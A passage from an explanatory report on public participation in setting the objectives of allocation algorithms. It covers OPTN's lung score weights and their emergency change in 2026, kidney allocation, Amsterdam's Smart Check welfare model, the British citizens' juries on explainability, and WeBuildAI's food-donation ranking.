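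Other agencies would struggle to copy some of the conditions that helped. Dialysis patients typically spend 12 hours a week in treatment, so they see medical staff often, and some of the activists had doctors who sat on the policy committees. Transplants depend on donations, which gives OPTN a strong reason to keep the public's trust. A benefits agency looking for fraud doesn't need its claimants' goodwill in the same way.

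### Lungs and the comparison exercise

For lungs, OPTN has gone further and given each aim a numerical weight. Since March 2023, every candidate has had a composite score out of 100, made up of points for urgency, likely survival after the transplant, biological disadvantage, access and efficiency. OPTN (2021) says it started with lungs partly because the lung rules already used formulas for survival before and after a transplant.

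OPTN ran a public exercise in 2020 to help set the weights, using a method called the analytic hierarchy process. Participants compared two aims at a time and said how much more important one was than the other. If someone considers urgency twice as important as access and four times as important as efficiency, and access twice as important as efficiency, the three weights are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, or 57%, 29% and 14%. Real answers are rarely this consistent, so the method finds the weights that fit them best.

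The results were advisory. The lung committee chose the weights, and it also had simulations of the effects of different weights. In one set of simulations, Valapour and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list would fall by 36% to 47%, with larger falls when efficiency had less weight and urgency had more.

*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the first national and multicentre studies, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list. But patients with blood type O, who can accept lungs from fewer donors, began to get fewer transplants, which the simulations had not predicted. In September 2023, OPTN gave these patients more points.

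### How the lung weights changed in 2026

In October 2025 the federal agency that oversees OPTN reported that organs were increasingly going to patients out of the official order. OPTN's board thought long journeys and complicated logistics were partly to blame. On 20 November it voted to give efficiency more weight in lung allocation, using an emergency procedure that postponed public comment until after the change. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) sets out the new weights, which took effect on 7 May 2026.

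| Aim | Since March 2023 | Since 7 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over one year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Biological disadvantage (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15 | 14.17 |
| Access (children and previous living donors) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Efficiency (distance from the donor) | 10 | 15 |

The board multiplied every other weight by 85/90, which kept their proportions the same. It also replaced the scale that turns distance into points, which made far more difference than the change in weights, which looks modest in the table.

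Under the old scale, a patient at a hospital 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.3 points fewer than one at a hospital 400 nautical miles away. Under the new scale the gap is 9 points, about seven times as large, while the weight on efficiency has gone up by half.

To see what 9 points can do, compare them with the points for urgency. For patients aged 12 or over, these are now

23.61 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

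where d is the number of days the patient is expected to live over the next year without a transplant. Take two adults who differ only in urgency and distance. The nearer one, 400 miles away, should survive the year without a transplant and so gets no points for urgency. Under the old rules, the patient 1,000 miles away came first if d was below about 275 days. Now that patient comes first only if d is below about 102.

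The British government's guidance, discussed earlier, warns against setting weights by general importance alone. A member of the public who said in 2020 that urgency mattered much more than efficiency could not have known how many days of someone's life a distance of 600 miles would outweigh. Anyone running such an exercise should ask participants to compare pairs of patients as well as pairs of criteria such as urgency and efficiency.

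### Objections to the emergency vote

The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patients' group, says the doctors and transplant recipients on OPTN's lung committee unanimously opposed the change because they feared that more people in urgent need would die waiting. Three days before the board's vote, the committee was still looking at simulations of several distance scales and efficiency weights (OPTN, 2025).

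The board's argument was serious, because if hospitals and organ agencies don't follow the official order, the weights no longer determine who gets a lung, however carefully the public chose them. OPTN also said that out-of-order offers might have been hiding the true effect of its correction for blood type O. It admitted that the new weights would not completely solve the problem.

The public comments that OPTN collected in May 2026 include several strong objections. One doctor wrote that public scrutiny had already reduced the number of organs going to patients out of order before the change, and that OPTN should have enforced its existing rules. Neeraj Sinha pointed out that the board took nearly six months to put its emergency measure into effect, which suggests it had time to consult. Sinha also noted that the change cut the extra points for blood type O that OPTN had added to correct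 its earlier mistake. Two transplant directors in Florida feared that older patients with scarred lungs would suffer, because they may need offers from farther away.

These commenters chose to write in, so their comments don't show what most patients think. The comments do show how weak the public's role was. The comparison exercise helped to set the weights but gave nobody the power to stop the board from changing them. The change expires after twelve months unless the board takes public comments and then adopts it permanently or replaces it.

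Kidney allocation doesn't use a composite score yet. The committee has been working on one for years and wants it to replace categories with hard boundaries, such as the current cut-off at the top 20% of expected survival. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) describes itself as an update and "not a proposed policy change at this time".

The committee now has much better tools than it had in 2008. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes a program that simulates a year of kidney allocation in about 15 seconds instead of more than six hours. The researchers used it to test thousands of policies and built a website where committee members could explore the results. Software like this can discard every policy that another one dominates. The committee still has to choose among the rest, which took ten years last time.

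### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam planned to use a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation for error or fraud. Some of the people consulted did not want the system at all, whereas the participants in the American cases all wanted the system to find someone a transplant. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, reconstructs what happened.

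Amsterdam had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, in a scandal that brought down the national government in 2021. The city's developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and left out nationality, age and gender. They consulted outside experts and the Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and advocates that advises the city on welfare.

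The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. When the developers tested their first version, it wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than other applicants. They gave the training cases different weights to even out the errors, and the gap shrank.

The Participation Council objected to the project itself. Its members feared discrimination and questioned whether the city needed such a tool, so a fairer error rate did not resolve their objections. But the council could only advise, and the city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023.

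Over three months, the city ran Smart Check on roughly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. It was also biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. The responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project that November.

Smart Check, like Chicago's heat list, failed to meet its own goals, so its end was not a victory for the recipients' council. If the pilot had gone well, the city would have had to decide whether to overrule the people it had consulted. Stopping also meant going back to selection by caseworkers, which may be biased too.

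Still, the city agreed on tests before the launch, ran them on real applications, and stopped when the results were bad, something few agencies do. The pilot also shows why a fairness test on old data isn't enough, since the bias the developers had reduced came back in a different form.

### Citizens' juries on accuracy and explanation

The British juries of 2019 considered only how much accuracy people would give up to get an explanation. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports the results. Two juries of 18 people, chosen to reflect the general public, met for five days each in Coventry and Manchester. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, helped set them up.

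Jurors heard from expert witnesses and compared three imaginary systems. The most accurate could not explain its decisions, the least accurate explained them fully, and the third was in between. They voted separately on four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, screening job applicants, and deciding whether an offender should take a rehabilitation course instead of being charged.

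In the two medical cases, jurors favoured accuracy. For jobs and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. They reasoned that a correct stroke diagnosis may save a life even if nobody can say how the computer reached it, while a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time. They also thought explanations would help people find bias.

The regulator used the juries' conclusions in official guidance on explaining decisions made with AI, which it published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. The guidance treats the setting as important when an organisation decides what to explain. The juries did not have a particular AI system to approve or reject.

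One weakness is that the question took the objective for granted. A stroke diagnosis is fairly clearly right or wrong, but jurors who wanted explanations for hiring decisions may have doubted the measure of a good employee. The 36 jurors could give considered reasons, but their votes are a poor estimate of how the whole country would vote.

### Building a model of one's own preferences

WeBuildAI gave its participants more direct control. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations serving people in need. The dispute was over which organisation should get each donation. Sending it to the nearest one saves volunteers' time, but the poorest neighbourhoods may be farther away.

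Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff each compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, local poverty and how recently they had received food. A program learned a model of each participant's preferences from the answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, compare it with the learned model and choose the one that represented them better.

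For each new donation, every model ranks the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings using the Borda count, a voting method that gives a recipient more points the higher each model ranks it. The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, giving the most weight to the charity's staff and the least to donors. A dispatcher then sees the highest-ranked organisations and makes the final choice.

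The researchers compared the system with the charity's past decisions. The system would have sent more food to poorer areas without making volunteers travel farther, which comes close to passing the dominance test described earlier. Participants said that taking part had made them think more about fairness and see how hard the staff's decisions were.

Comparing concrete cases avoids the trouble with the lung exercise, because people can see how far away and how poor each organisation is. But their answers still depend on which facts the researchers show them. Participants never had to give each other reasons, which is Wong's objection to deciding such questions by poll. The method also worked among people who all wanted to feed the hungry. If half the participants thought the charity should close, averaging their rankings would make no sense.

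### Which procedures changed the objective

| Procedure | Participants' power | Effect on the objective | Evidence that losers accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Advisory, with some seats on the board | Ended the plan to maximise life-years | Interviews with people involved |
| Lung weights | Advisory | Helped to set the weights, which the board later changed | Critical public comments |
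| Smart Check | Advisory | None, though the city later dropped the tool | The recipients' council objected throughout |
| Citizens' juries | Advisory | None, as the systems were imaginary | Nobody lost anything |
| WeBuildAI | Built the ranking rule | Set the weights within a fixed task | Participants' views only |

Participants had the most influence when the objective had not yet been chosen and someone could show them who would lose out. Grawe spoke in Dallas before OPTN had committed to a formula, and the simulations made the objection hard to dismiss. In Amsterdam, the city had already chosen the project's purpose when it consulted the council, so members could either help improve the model or oppose it, and they chose to oppose it.

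Patients had seats on OPTN's board in both cases, so formal power does not by itself explain why the board listened to older kidney patients in 2007 but overrode its own lung committee in 2025. The kidney reformers had years to work and faced no crisis, while the board in the lung case believed it was dealing with an emergency.

None of these procedures included a test of whether the way a decision is made makes the people who lose by it more willing to accept it. OPTN could test this when it next changes the lung weights, by explaining the public process to a randomly chosen half of the patients whose scores fall and then asking both halves whether they regard the new rule as legitimate. Similar answers from the two halves would be evidence that the process itself does little to help people accept losing.
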